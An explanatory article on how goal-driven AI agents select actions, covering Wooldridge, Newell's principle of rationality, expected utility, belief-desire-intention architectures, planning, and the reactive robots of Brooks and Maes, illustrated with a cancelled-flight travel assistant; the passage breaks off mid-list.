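# Goal-driven agents: how a system selects its own actions from its goals and knowledge

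## What does it mean for a system to choose its own actions?

In computer science and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time. A goal-driven agent compares the actions available to it and takes the one that, according to its knowledge, would best serve its goals. By contrast, a thermostat follows a fixed rule that links temperature to a switch, and a pocket calculator does nothing until someone presses a key.

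Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that it still has no standard definition and that two leading AI companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic's wording is closer to the question of choice because it concerns who controls how the work is done, while OpenAI's concerns who does it. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) finds that the newer term "agentic" often maps directly onto concepts that agent researchers worked out decades ago, and those concepts are still the clearest place to begin.

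### Agent, environment and policy

Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. "Autonomous" means only that the system can act without people or other systems intervening. The environment may be physical, like a room or a reactor, or it may be software. One of Wooldridge's examples is xbiff, a utility that monitors a user's incoming email and changes an icon on the screen when there are unread messages.

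The thermostat is the simplest case. Its sensor produces one of two signals, "too cold" or "OK", and a rule for each signal turns the heating on or off. Turning the heating on usually warms the room, but not if someone has left the door open. Like nearly every other agent, the thermostat influences its environment without fully controlling it. Larger agents have more actions, many with preconditions. An agent cannot lift a table that is too heavy for it, or buy a Ferrari without the money. Action selection is the process of deciding which action to perform, which Wooldridge calls the key problem facing an agent.

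In Wooldridge's notation an agent is a function:

action: S* → A

S is the set of states the environment can be in, S* is the set of all sequences of those states, and A is the set of actions. The agent's function, S* → A, takes the sequence of states the agent has encountered so far and returns its next action. AI researchers now usually call such a function a policy and allow it to be random, so the same history can lead to different actions with certain probabilities. The environment's function, env: S × A → ℘(S), takes the present state and the agent's action and returns the set of states that might follow. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic, and an observer who knows env can predict the next state from the present state and the action.

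A policy specifies what the agent would do in each circumstance, but not how the agent selects that action. Wooldridge calls two agents "behaviourally equivalent" if they produce the same possible histories in every environment. Such agents could still differ completely inside. One might look up its action in a table while the other works through the consequences of each option. Whether a system chooses its own actions depends partly on this inner process, so the policy alone is not enough to answer the question.

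A goal-driven agent chooses its actions using its knowledge and goals. Its knowledge is what it takes to be true about its world and the effects of its actions. The agent's senses limit this knowledge. In Wooldridge's example, a thermostat that registers only "too cold" and "OK" cannot tell whether John Major is Prime Minister. Knowledge in this sense can also be false. An agent's database may list valve 221 as open when it is shut, because a sensor has failed or the information is out of date.

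A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's choices are organised to bring about or maintain. As Wooldridge points out, every programmer who writes a procedure has a goal for it, namely the effect it should have if its assumptions hold. But that goal is only in the programmer's mind, so an ordinary procedure runs through its steps even when the environment has changed in the meantime or the reason for running it has lapsed. In a goal-driven agent, the goal helps determine which action the agent selects. The computer scientist Allen Newell named this link between goals and actions the principle of rationality. The agent need not set its own goals. People may set the goal and let the agent choose only the means (executive autonomy), or they may build an agent that can also form and refuse goals (motivational autonomy).

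### Objects and agents

When programmers first met these ideas, they often saw nothing new in them, because ordinary software already contains self-contained units that hold data and do things. An object-oriented program consists of objects, each with methods, which are pieces of code that other objects can call. An object representing a bank account, for instance, might hold a balance and have a method for withdrawing money.

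Wooldridge replies that an object controls its data but not its behaviour. A programmer can make the balance private, so that no other object can access it directly. But once the programmer makes the withdrawal method public, any other object can call it at any time, and the caller decides whether the code runs. An agent can only request an action from another agent, which decides whether to perform it. Wooldridge repeats the slogan "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." Two years later, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, Wooldridge and Ciancarini changed the ending to "because they want to".

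An agent differs from an ordinary program object if, before acting on a request, it checks the request against its own objectives and can refuse it. It does not have to "want" anything in a stronger sense. A single program seldom needs this check, because the same designers made all its objects and can assume a common purpose. That assumption fails when different organisations build the agents. For example, a purchasing agent and a sales agent that belong to different firms should not be able to run each other's code at will.

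Jennings (2000) argues in *On agent-based software engineering* that objects encapsulate their state and their behaviour, or "more accurately behaviour realisation", but "fail to encapsulate behaviour activation or action choice". An object keeps the way it carries out an action inside itself, out of the reach of others, but the caller decides whether and when the object carries it out. Jennings saw a practical advantage in moving that choice inside the agent. An agent can select actions according to its actual local situation, whereas a caller has only its own picture of that situation, and other systems cannot divert the agent from its objectives merely by sending requests.

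The contrast between agents and objects concerns where a decision is made while the system is running. It doesn't depend on the programming language, since Wooldridge grants that a programmer can build an agent out of objects by writing a method that first decides whether to run. Nor does it make an agent independent of its makers, who wrote or trained the test it applies.

Wooldridge and Ciancarini add another difference. Agents run in a continual loop, observing the environment, updating their internal state, then selecting and executing an action, while objects stay idle until something calls them. This difference concerns what starts a system, which is separate from what the system does once started. Jennings's phrase covers both, the first as "activation" and the second as "choice".

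### What starts an action and what selects it

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) distinguishes activity triggered by a user's request, activity triggered by an external event, and activity that begins with the agent's own review of the situation. Whatever the trigger, the system must then select an action, either by following a fixed or learned link from situation to action or by comparing what the available actions would lead to. How activity starts and how the action is selected vary independently, as the table shows, although discussions of autonomy often assume that a system that starts by itself must also weigh its options.

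| | A fixed or learned link selects the action | A comparison of outcomes selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A request starts it** | A calculator; an object whose method another object calls | A chatbot that plans a journey when a user asks for one |
| **An event or the system itself starts it** | A thermostat | An assistant that monitors a journey and replans when something goes wrong |

A chatbot is request-driven. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) calls language models passive because they produce output only in response to input. Once it has a request, though, the model can do real planning, working out the means to an end. If a user asks for a week in Italy with two small children and no car, the model may draft a route, find that one leg takes nine hours, and try another. *From Language to Action* (2025) describes the ability of such models to "reason and plan when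 asked".

The thermostat has the opposite combination. It acts without being asked, and will switch the heating on at four in the morning in an empty house, but it doesn't compare possible actions. If the front door is open in January, it will keep the heating on until someone comes home and closes the door.

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026), a survey of research on how people interact with such systems, reports that developers and researchers often call software "proactive" when it sends reminders or recommends content, although its mechanism differs fundamentally from that of a system that anticipates its user's goals and acts on them. Under the stricter test in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a decision is proactive only if neither the current request nor a preset rule has already settled it. A timer that the user set in advance goes off unprompted, but it fails this test because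 the rule fully determines when it goes off. An agent that receives a vague request and weighs carrying it out against asking what the person meant can be making a proactive decision, even though the person spoke first. Choosing the wording of an answer that the user has already requested is not a proactive decision.

The same definition counts silence as an option, alongside asking, assisting and acting. That seems right, because an assistant that considers interrupting its user during a meeting and holds back has made a decision just as much as one that interrupts. But an observer may be unable to tell the assistant that held back from one that was never going to do anything.

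### The senses of "reactive"

"Reactive" has several meanings in this literature, and some of them conflict. A reactive agent usually means one that acts on the present situation through fixed or learned links, without comparing outcomes. Wooldridge and Ciancarini note that such systems are easy to build as lookup tables that match stimuli to responses. Wooldridge's formal definition is slightly different. It treats a "purely reactive" agent as a function S → A, which takes only the present state and ignores the history. The thermostat fits both definitions. A chess program that chose moves from the present position alone would fit the formal definition even if it compared thousands of possible continuations before each move, so an agent that ignores history may still compare outcomes.

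Software engineers use the word "reactive" much more broadly. Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, singled out a class of systems whose behaviour is particularly hard to describe. The idea grew out of work on the Lavi, a fighter aircraft that Israel Aircraft Industries was developing in the early 1980s. Harel (2009) recalls in *Statecharts in the Making* that the engineers knew the exact algorithm for measuring the distance to a target, but could not easily say what happened when the pilot pressed a certain button under certain conditions. The answers were scattered through a two-volume specification, and by the eighth or ninth question even the air force could not answer. The aircraft's responses to events over time were far harder to describe than any single calculation.

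Manna and Pnueli, in their book on proving reactive systems correct, define them as systems that maintain an ongoing interaction with their environment rather than computing a final value and stopping. Their examples include air traffic control systems and the programs that run trains. The definition does not specify how a system selects its responses, so a goal-driven agent that keeps observing and acting is also reactive in this sense.

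Writers on today's assistants use "reactive" in another sense. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes conventional assistants as "predominantly reactive" because they generate a response when a user issues a request. Here the word means request-driven, so even a chatbot that plans elaborately would be reactive.

Wooldridge considers reactivity a merit. An intelligent agent should respond in good time to changes around it and also take the initiative in pursuing its goals. Either ability is easy to build alone, but balancing the two is hard. Wooldridge compares the failures to two kinds of manager, one who presses on with a doomed project and one who keeps switching projects and finishes none. In 1999, he considered the problem essentially still open.

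### A cancelled flight

*Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) describes an early version of the travelling assistant, a hypothetical digital assistant that learns from an email that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, "without prompting", starts to look into travel arrangements. A small mishap on such a journey is enough to distinguish between the kinds of system.

Suppose a traveller has a meeting in another city at ten in the morning. At nine the evening before, the airline cancels her early flight. The next flight leaves at eleven, after the meeting begins. A night train would get her there by eight.

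One assistant follows the rule "if cancelled, book the next flight". When a traveller's flight is cancelled, the rule selects the action and the assistant books the eleven o'clock flight, which is too late for her meeting. The rule's writer assumed that the next flight would be soon enough, and the assistant does not check that assumption. It acted without a request, but by the test in *Proactive Service Agents* it did not make a proactive decision.

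Another assistant is reactive, meaning only that it waits for the traveller to ask. If she has gone to bed early, it does nothing until morning, when the train has left. But if she sees the airline's message and asks how she can still get there, it may compare flights, trains and hire cars and find the best answer of all.

The goal-driven assistant aims to get its owner to the meeting. It detects the cancellation, works out when each alternative would arrive, rejects the flight and chooses the train. These steps all depend on the information it has, so if it has last month's timetable in memory, it may choose a train that no longer runs. Its designers must also decide how far it should act on its choice. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* distinguishes between preparing material, suggesting a course of action for review, and carrying it out without further confirmation. The assistant could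 list the options for its owner, suggest the train, or buy the ticket without asking her.

Anyone who has read the rule can predict what the rule-following assistant will book, and can change the booking by changing the rule. To predict what the goal-driven assistant will do, an observer needs to know its goal, its beliefs about the timetable and the options available to it. If someone stops it from booking the train, it may hire a car instead. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) links risks from persistent goals and irreversible actions to agents that decide what to do and how to proceed. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that an agent running on a language model can be harder to predict and control than a traditionally programmed one, because it relies on prompts and may behave randomly.

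## How do goals and knowledge determine an action?

The goal-driven assistant chose the night train because its goal was to get the traveller to her meeting and it believed the train would arrive in time. People explain each other's actions in the same way. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, turned this kind of explanation into a law of behaviour for agents. Engineers can describe one computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logic or a running program. Each level has its own parts and laws, so a programmer can work without knowing about the circuits. Newell proposed one more level, above the program, at which the system is an agent. Its parts are a set of goals, a set of actions and a physical body that carries out the actions, and the agent processes knowledge.

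### The principle of rationality

Goals and knowledge determine an action through a single law, the principle of rationality. If an agent knows that an available action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell deliberately did not specify how an agent makes this selection, so agents with very different internal workings could all follow the principle. Anyone who says of a neighbour "Sure, he'll fix it. He knows about cars" is applying the principle, because they predict his action from a goal and some knowledge without any theory of his brain.

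Newell uses "select" to mean only adding an action to a set of candidates. The agent then takes one of the candidates, if it physically can. A physical limit affects the selection only if the agent knows about it. For example, an assistant that does not know its owner's bank card has expired will select buying a ticket and then fail to buy one.

Newell added two auxiliary principles. Under the principle of equipotence of acceptable actions, if two actions would each achieve the goal, the agent selects both. For example, if the train and a dawn flight from another airport would both get the traveller to the meeting, both become candidates, and the principle does not rank the cheaper one higher.

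When an agent has several goals, Newell proposed that it prefer actions that satisfy them together, a rule he called joint goal satisfaction. If the actions in set A₁ serve one goal and the actions in set A₂ serve another, the agent selects only the actions that are in both sets, A₁ ∩ A₂. Suppose the assistant also has the goal of spending less than 100 euros. The train and the flight serve the goal of reaching the meeting, while the train and staying at home serve the goal of saving money. Only the train serves both. Newell observed that general goals, such as keeping down cost or effort, often narrow many workable actions to one.

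The two sets of actions may not overlap. If the train is full, for example, the only way to reach the meeting costs too much, and the agent needs some preference between its goals. It also needs a way to handle uncertainty, because the principle refers to actions that "will lead" to a goal, and a traveller is seldom sure that an action will. Newell pointed to decision theory for both extensions, though he argued that no such extension would settle every case.

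### Weighing uncertain outcomes

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, replaces "leads to the goal" with a calculation. For an action a:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent's knowledge determines P(o | a), the probability it assigns to a possible outcome o if it takes action a. Its goals determine U(o), the utility of that outcome, which is a number for how good the outcome is. The agent multiplies the two for each outcome and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility, EU(a). It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

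In *Planning Agents*, Pollock describes a convenient form of this calculation for plans, which multiplies the value of the goal by the probability of reaching it, then subtracts the expected cost of carrying out the plan. Suppose arriving in time is worth 1,000 euros to the traveller. The train costs 90 euros and, as far as the assistant knows, arrives in time with probability 0.9. The dawn flight costs 240 euros and has a probability of 0.7, because the other airport is often foggy. The table shows each option's score at first, after the assistant learns of a rail strike that cuts the train's probability to 0.3, and after the organisers cancel the meeting, which makes arriving worth nothing.

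| Option | At first | After news of the strike | After the meeting is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night train | 0.9 × 1,000 − 90 = 810 | 0.3 × 1,000 − 90 = 210 | −90 |
| Dawn flight | 0.7 × 1,000 − 240 = 460 | 460 | −240 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant first chooses the train, switches to the flight when it learns of the strike, and doesn't travel when the meeting is cancelled. The strike changed one of its beliefs and the cancellation changed the value of its goal, so its choice changed each time without anyone rewriting a rule. The assistant that follows the rule "if cancelled, book the next flight" would need a new rule for strikes, another for cancelled meetings, and probably more for the combinations.

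The flight scores higher than the train only when the train's probability falls below 0.55, so a rumour of minor delays would not change the choice. The choice also depends on how much arriving is worth. If the strike is on but arriving is worth only 350, the train scores 15 and the flight 5, and the assistant goes back to the train because the flight's better odds no longer justify its price.

An assistant that relies on last year's strike announcement will pay 150 euros more for a lower chance of arriving, even though its arithmetic is correct.

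The choice also depends on the rule for combining the numbers. Newell mentions minimising the maximum loss as another way to deal with risk. An assistant that followed this rule would compare only the worst cases, which are losing 90 euros on the train, 240 on the flight and nothing by staying at home. It would stay at home even in the first column, although it had the same beliefs and goals as the assistant that took the train. So an agent's goals and knowledge determine its action only when combined with such a rule, which designers have to choose.

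### The belief-desire-intention cycle

An agent could in principle redo this calculation at every moment. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) accept this as a plausible model for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. But a real agent takes time to compute, and meanwhile the world may change in ways that undermine its assumptions. For example, the last beds on the night train may sell out while the assistant is comparing every route across the country.

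Their remedy draws on the philosophy of human action. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which shape a person's later reasoning as well as their behaviour. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing everything else they could do that day. They work out how to get there, ignore invitations that clash with it, and plan the rest of the day around it. This commitment saves a great deal of thought. The plan can stay partial, because working out details too early is often wasted effort. Bratman and colleagues give the example of an agent who decides to buy a book and leaves open which credit card to use.

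Engineers built this idea into software as the belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI. Beliefs are the agent's knowledge, desires are the outcomes or options that the agent might pursue, and intentions are those to which it has committed itself. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, set out the main loop of such a system. With some details from Wooldridge's account, the travelling assistant's version runs as follows:

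1. It observes. At nine in the evening the airline's message arrives.
2. It updates its beliefs, removing the early flight from the list of flights that will run.
3. It generates options that fit its beliefs and its existing intention to get the traveller to her meeting: the night train and the dawn flight.
4. It deliberates and commits to an option, say the train, which becomes a new intention.
5. It picks a plan for that intention, such as buying a ticket, ordering a taxi and sending the traveller the details.
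6. It acts, carrying out the next step of the plan.
7. It reconsiders, dropping any intention that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and returns to the beginning.

Wooldridge writes the core of the cycle as four functions. If p is what the agent has just perceived, and B, D and I are its sets of beliefs, desires and intentions, then on each pass

B′ = brf(B, p), D′ = options(B′, I), I′ = filter(B′, D′, I), action = execute(I′)

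where brf stands for "belief revision function". The old intentions, I, feed into both options and filter, so what the agent has already decided affects what it considers next. Wooldridge also requires that I′ contain only members of I and D′. In other words, the agent cannot acquire an intention from nowhere. It must either have held the intention already or have just generated it as an option. The options function does a second job as well: it breaks intentions down into more concrete ones, from "reach the meeting" to "take the train" to "buy a ticket", until it arrives at something the agent can do immediately.

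Rao and Georgeff show how this scheme relates to expected utility. They start from a decision tree, a diagram of branching futures in which some forks represent the agent's choices and others represent chance. They split the tree at every chance fork, making a separate tree for each way chance might turn out. In the travel example, one tree would contain the strike and the other would not. Each tree is a possible world in which only the agent's choices remain. The probabilities of the worlds represent the agent's beliefs, the payoffs along the branches represent its desires, and the branches it picks represent its intentions. Where nobody has good estimates of the probabilities and payoffs, Rao and Georgeff reduce them to yes or no, so that the agent either believes something or does not.

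Practical BDI systems depart further from the calculation. The Procedural Reasoning System, one of the earliest, takes its plans from a human-written library. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a set of steps. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in the mid-1990s, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, one for each arriving aircraft and several for the traffic as a whole. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories for the aircraft agents, so the designers had made part of the comparison in advance. An agent that matches events to prepared plans may be closer to a rule-follower than the terms "belief" and "desire" suggest, especially if only one plan ever fits.

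The plan library is easy to extend because a programmer can add a plan without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing the Fortran rules for pilots' reasoning in an air-combat simulator with plans cut the time to change tactics from two months to less than a day. This is the builders' experience with a single system, and some of the gain might have come from rewriting old Fortran.

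### How firmly to hold to a plan

An agent with a plan needs to know when to abandon it. Rao and Georgeff contrast two traditional answers. Decision theory requires a new calculation whenever circumstances change, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end. Neither suits a world that changes while the agent is working.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three strategies between these extremes and expresses them in a logic that designers can also use to verify an agent's behaviour. In the table, φ is the state the agent intends to bring about, BEL marks what it believes, and GOAL marks what it has as a goal. The symbol ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and "optional ◇φ" means that φ comes true at some point in at least one future that is still possible.

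| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that it can | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) |

Suppose the assistant intends to get its owner to the other city by ten. If a snowstorm closes every road, railway and airport, a blindly committed assistant keeps trying to book transport, while a single-minded one gives up. If the organisers cancel the meeting and the trains are running, the single-minded assistant still sends her, because the journey is still possible. An open-minded assistant drops the trip, because getting her there is no longer its goal. It would also give up in the snowstorm, although its condition for giving up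 doesn't refer to possibility. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable, so when it stops believing the journey is possible, it loses the goal as well.

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a blindly committed agent can drop an intention only once it believes it has succeeded. They also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, so the agent must eventually believe it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must add the assumption that its beliefs are true. They acknowledge that real agents often cannot meet this assumption.

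Commitment can lead to a different action from the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose the assistant has committed single-mindedly to the train, but has not yet paid, when the strike cuts the train's probability to 0.3. The assistant stays with the train because it is still possible, even though the flight is now better by 250 points. The agent that ordered landings in OASIS behaved the same way. It kept to its sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time. A shift in the wind before then did not make it recalculate, although choosing by expected utility would have required a new sequence. Designers can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means once it has chosen them.

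Bratman and colleagues describe how an agent handles options that come up while it is carrying out a plan. A quick filter discards any option that conflicts with the plan, so the agent doesn't have to think about it. An override lets some conflicting options through, such as those that could bring large savings. They call an agent cautious when the override makes it reconsider and bold when it carries on regardless.

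Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube in a faulty screen. When she arrives, she finds that someone has merely turned the contrast down. She reconsiders and turns it up, which saves an expensive tube, so her caution is worthwhile. In a second version, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie deliberates at length and chooses repair, which is slightly better than replacement, but the improvement doesn't justify the time she spent deliberating. In a third, she ignores a spare tube she finds on site, although it is slightly better than the one she brought. Her boldness is a mistake if comparing the tubes would have been quick, but sensible if it would have kept her from more important jobs.

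No designer can tune the override so that the agent deliberates only when deliberation is worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with such an override would not need to deliberate. Whenever it was about to reconsider, the new option would be better, so it could take that option straight away. Designers therefore have to accept that the agent will sometimes deliberate needlessly and sometimes fail to deliberate when it should, and try to keep the serious mistakes rare.

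How often an agent should reconsider its plans depends on how fast its world changes. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in simulation by comparing bold agents, which never reconsidered, with cautious agents, which did so constantly. According to Wooldridge's summary, bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed failing plans and new opportunities. The simulated world was very simple, so the results are better evidence for this general pattern than for how often an agent should reconsider in an airport or as a travel assistant.

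### Planning as search

An agent without a suitable plan in its library has to construct one. To do this, it needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict the results of its actions. Many classical planning programs use a format called STRIPS, which describes each action by three lists: its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. For example, "take the night train" might require the traveller to be at the station with a ticket. Afterwards, it is true that she is in the other city and false that she is in her home city.

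Planning is a search through possible sequences of actions. The program can work backwards from the goal. If the goal is for a traveller to be in another city, it finds that taking the train would get her there, but that she must first have a ticket and be at the station. It then looks for actions that meet those two requirements, and finds buying a ticket and taking a taxi. The search ends when everything still required is already true. The resulting plan is to buy the ticket, take the taxi to the station, and then take the train.

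Searching through every possible sequence of actions is easy for three steps, but the number of sequences grows very fast. An agent with ten available actions at each step has a thousand sequences of three steps, a hundred million of eight, and ten thousand trillion of sixteen. Hierarchical planning reduces the search by planning coarse steps first. In Pollock's example, a person can adopt a plan to fly to Los Angeles before knowing the flight times and fill in the details later. The person expects to find a way to carry out the coarse step, but might not.

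The world model is also hard to write. Pollock considers a plan for feeding a cat: open a can, put the food in a bowl, and put the bowl in front of the cat. This usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse, comatose, or frightened by the dishwasher, and the list of exceptions is endless. Researchers call this the qualification problem. The ramification problem is a similar difficulty with an action's effects. Eating makes the cat slightly heavier, which nobody would bother to write down unless the cat were balancing on a board about to give way. People who write the model beforehand must guess which exceptions and effects will matter, and Pollock argues that they can hardly do this without first solving the planning problem themselves.

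Pollock proposes that the agent reason about such facts while it plans, as questions come up, and settle for plans that are likely to work. Traditional planners looked for plans that were certain to succeed. They assumed that they knew everything relevant and that nothing important would happen except through their own actions. Both assumptions fail when the airline's message arrives at nine in the evening.

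Even a plan that is likely to work may not be the best one. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent can neither aim to find optimal plans nor simply rank plans by expected value. For example, a plan for a journey may score far higher than a plan for buying groceries, but that is no reason to go without food if there is time for both.

Newell's theory makes a similar idealisation, that an agent knows everything that follows from the facts it knows. Newell admitted that no person or machine does, but defended the idealisation as an approximation that works well in some cases and badly in others. It is good for predicting that people can find the bedroom in their own house, but poor for predicting what they will make of a new set of mathematical axioms after a few minutes' study. In Newell's account, the search that the agent actually performs underlies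 this idealised description. An agent with a deadline acts on the consequences it has worked out by then, so two agents with the same goals and stored facts may act differently because one searched further.

*Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reports that both practical experience and mathematical proof showed this kind of planning was intractable without major changes. From the 1980s onwards, those results led many researchers to try building agents that respond to their current situation without first making a plan.

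## How do reactive agents choose, and can they do the same work?

A reactive agent links situations to actions instead of searching through possible futures. Several of these links often apply at once, so the agent needs a way to choose among them. Designers have used ordered lists, wires that let one behaviour block another, and activation levels that rise and fall across a network.

### Rules in order of priority

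The simplest method is a list of condition-action rules in order of priority. On each cycle the agent goes down the list and carries out the first rule whose condition holds. *Hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* gives an example from a world of coloured blocks in stacks, in which the agent should end up holding a blue block:

1. If you are holding a blue block, stop.
2. If you are holding a block, drop it.
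3. If your gaze is on a blue block, grasp the top block of its stack.
4. If there is a blue block in view, fix your gaze on it.

Suppose a red block sits on the blue one. At first only the fourth rule applies, so the agent looks at the blue block. Then the third rule also applies and ranks higher, so the agent grasps the top block, which is red. The second rule makes it drop the red block. The blue block is now on top, so the agent grasps it, and the first rule ends the task.

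The agent's rules don't specify reaching the blue block as the purpose of moving the red one, though an observer might describe the move that way. The agent also doesn't track its progress through a plan, so if someone hands it the blue block halfway through, it stops at once.

The agent chooses an action by going down the list of rules, but the programmer already compared the actions when ordering the rules. The second rule would make the agent drop any block, and only the first rule's higher rank prevents it from dropping a blue one.

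### Brooks's layered robot

Robot control programs in the early 1980s usually passed information along a chain. One part interpreted the sensors, the next built a model of the surroundings, and others made a plan and drove the motors. The robot could do nothing until every part worked. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) divided the work into layers instead. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

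The first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its layers worked as follows:

1. The bottom layer avoids objects. It treats everything the sonar detects as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. One module adds up the forces, and another turns the robot away if the total is large enough. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead.
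2. The middle layer wanders. About every ten seconds it generates a new heading, adds the repulsive forces to it, and sends the result to the module that turns the robot.
3. The top layer explores. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, this layer looks for a corridor of free space and sends headings towards the far end. They replace the random headings, but the repulsive forces still bend them, so the robot swerves around people on its way.

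The modules are small machines that send each other messages over wires. A higher layer can suppress a message on its way into a module, blocking it for a set time and substituting another. It can also inhibit a module's output, which blocks the message without replacing it. The lower layers keep running throughout, so if the top layer stops producing headings, the robot goes back to wandering. If the middle layer fails too, the robot still avoids collisions.

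In the robot Allen, wiring that an engineer fixed in advance determines which message gets through. No module compares exploring with wandering and picks one. The robot's path is often a compromise between a heading from one layer and forces from another, so no single module computes it.

The robot Allen spent a few hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although people were careful to move slowly around it. With only the bottom layer running, two people could herd it through doorways. Sonar errors sometimes made the top layer aim for a point behind a wall. The robot then stopped where the pull of the target and the push of the wall roughly cancelled, until its inactivity triggered a search for another corridor.

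### The world as its own model

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) concluded from these robots that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses the right things often enough has less need for an internal model, which may be wrong.

Brooks's best example is Herbert, a robot that wandered through offices and stole empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules sent each other no messages. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm lined up with the can. Other modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed. Each step changed the world in a way that triggered the next. If a person handed Herbert a can, the hand would therefore grasp it and the arm would retract, even though the program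 had no instructions for taking cans from people.

Maes makes a broader case for reactive agents in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*. They act quickly because information passes through fewer stages and they do little or no searching. They are robust because no module is more critical than the rest, so a failure degrades the agent's behaviour without stopping it. They also cope with surprises because they rely much more on current sensor readings than on a model that may be out of date. They can run on very small hardware, and Brooks's group fitted three layers of control for a toy car onto one chip with 256 logic gates.

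But a robot can use the world as its model only for what its sensors can reach. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* describes how Herbert ran into this limit. When Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked the camera, so its searching behaviour took over and it never picked the can up. The builders had to add a timer that held the other behaviours back for a while, which amounted to a small memory that the robot had decided to grasp something. Toto, a later robot from the same laboratory, built and used a map.

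The travelling assistant would have the same limit. At nine in the evening, no sensor can detect a train arriving at eight the next morning. To act on that arrival, the assistant needs either a stored timetable to predict it or a rule written by someone who had a timetable.

### Maes's spreading-activation network

Pattie Maes, also at MIT, wanted an agent that reacted quickly but could pursue changing goals. Her paper *Adaptive Action Selection* (1991) describes a network in which each action has its own module. Like an action in the STRIPS planning format, a module lists its preconditions and effects. It also has an activation level, a number that measures how relevant the action currently is.

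Consider an agent that has an empty hand and a board within reach, and whose goal is a sanded board. At every time step the program does the following:

1. It adds activation from outside. The goal raises "sand board" in proportion to the goal's strength. The sight of the board and the empty hand raise "pick up board". Goals that the agent has already achieved, and should not undo, lower any module that would undo them.
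2. It spreads activation between modules. "Sand board" cannot run yet because the board is not in the hand, so it passes some activation back to "pick up board", which could supply that condition. "Pick up board" can run, so it passes some forward to "sand board". Each module also weakens those that would destroy its conditions, as "put board down" would for sanding.
3. It scales the levels down to keep the total within bounds.
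4. It looks at the modules that are ready to run and above a threshold. The one with the highest level runs, and its activation returns to zero. If two are equal, the program picks one at random.

"Pick up board" soon passes the threshold and runs. The board is then in the hand, so "sand board" can run too.

The last step selects the module with the highest activation, which depends on how many modules have raised and lowered each other's activation. Maes therefore describes action selection as a property of the whole network, not of any single module. Five settings adjust how the network selects actions. A higher threshold, for instance, gives activation longer to spread, so the agent acts more slowly but takes more steps ahead into account.

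Maes's network is only partly reactive in the sense used so far. It has explicit goals and a description of what each action should achieve, and a sequence of actions can gain activation before the agent takes the first step. An agent can therefore have goals and weigh outcomes in some form without a planner or a central chooser.

### Compiling a goal into a circuit

Reactive and goal-driven agents are harder to tell apart when a designer starts with a goal and builds a reactive agent from it. Kaelbling (1987) argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that a robot that follows a plan without checking its effects is acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings. Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein developed situated automata, an approach that produces goal-seeking behaviour without planning while the agent runs.

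According to Maes's survey, the designer writes a formal specification of the agent's goals, the ways to reduce them to simpler goals or actions, and the effects of those actions. A compiler turns this specification into a circuit that takes in sensor signals and puts out actions. The circuit contains no representation of the goals, which exist only in the designer's specification. Kaelbling and Rosenschein restricted goals and sensor signals to yes-or-no values, which let them prove that the circuit would select the right actions to fulfil the goals.

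The travelling assistant shows how little of the original reasoning has to survive. A designer could do its expected-utility calculation once and keep only the answers:

- If the meeting is off, do nothing.
- Otherwise, if there is a strike, book the flight.
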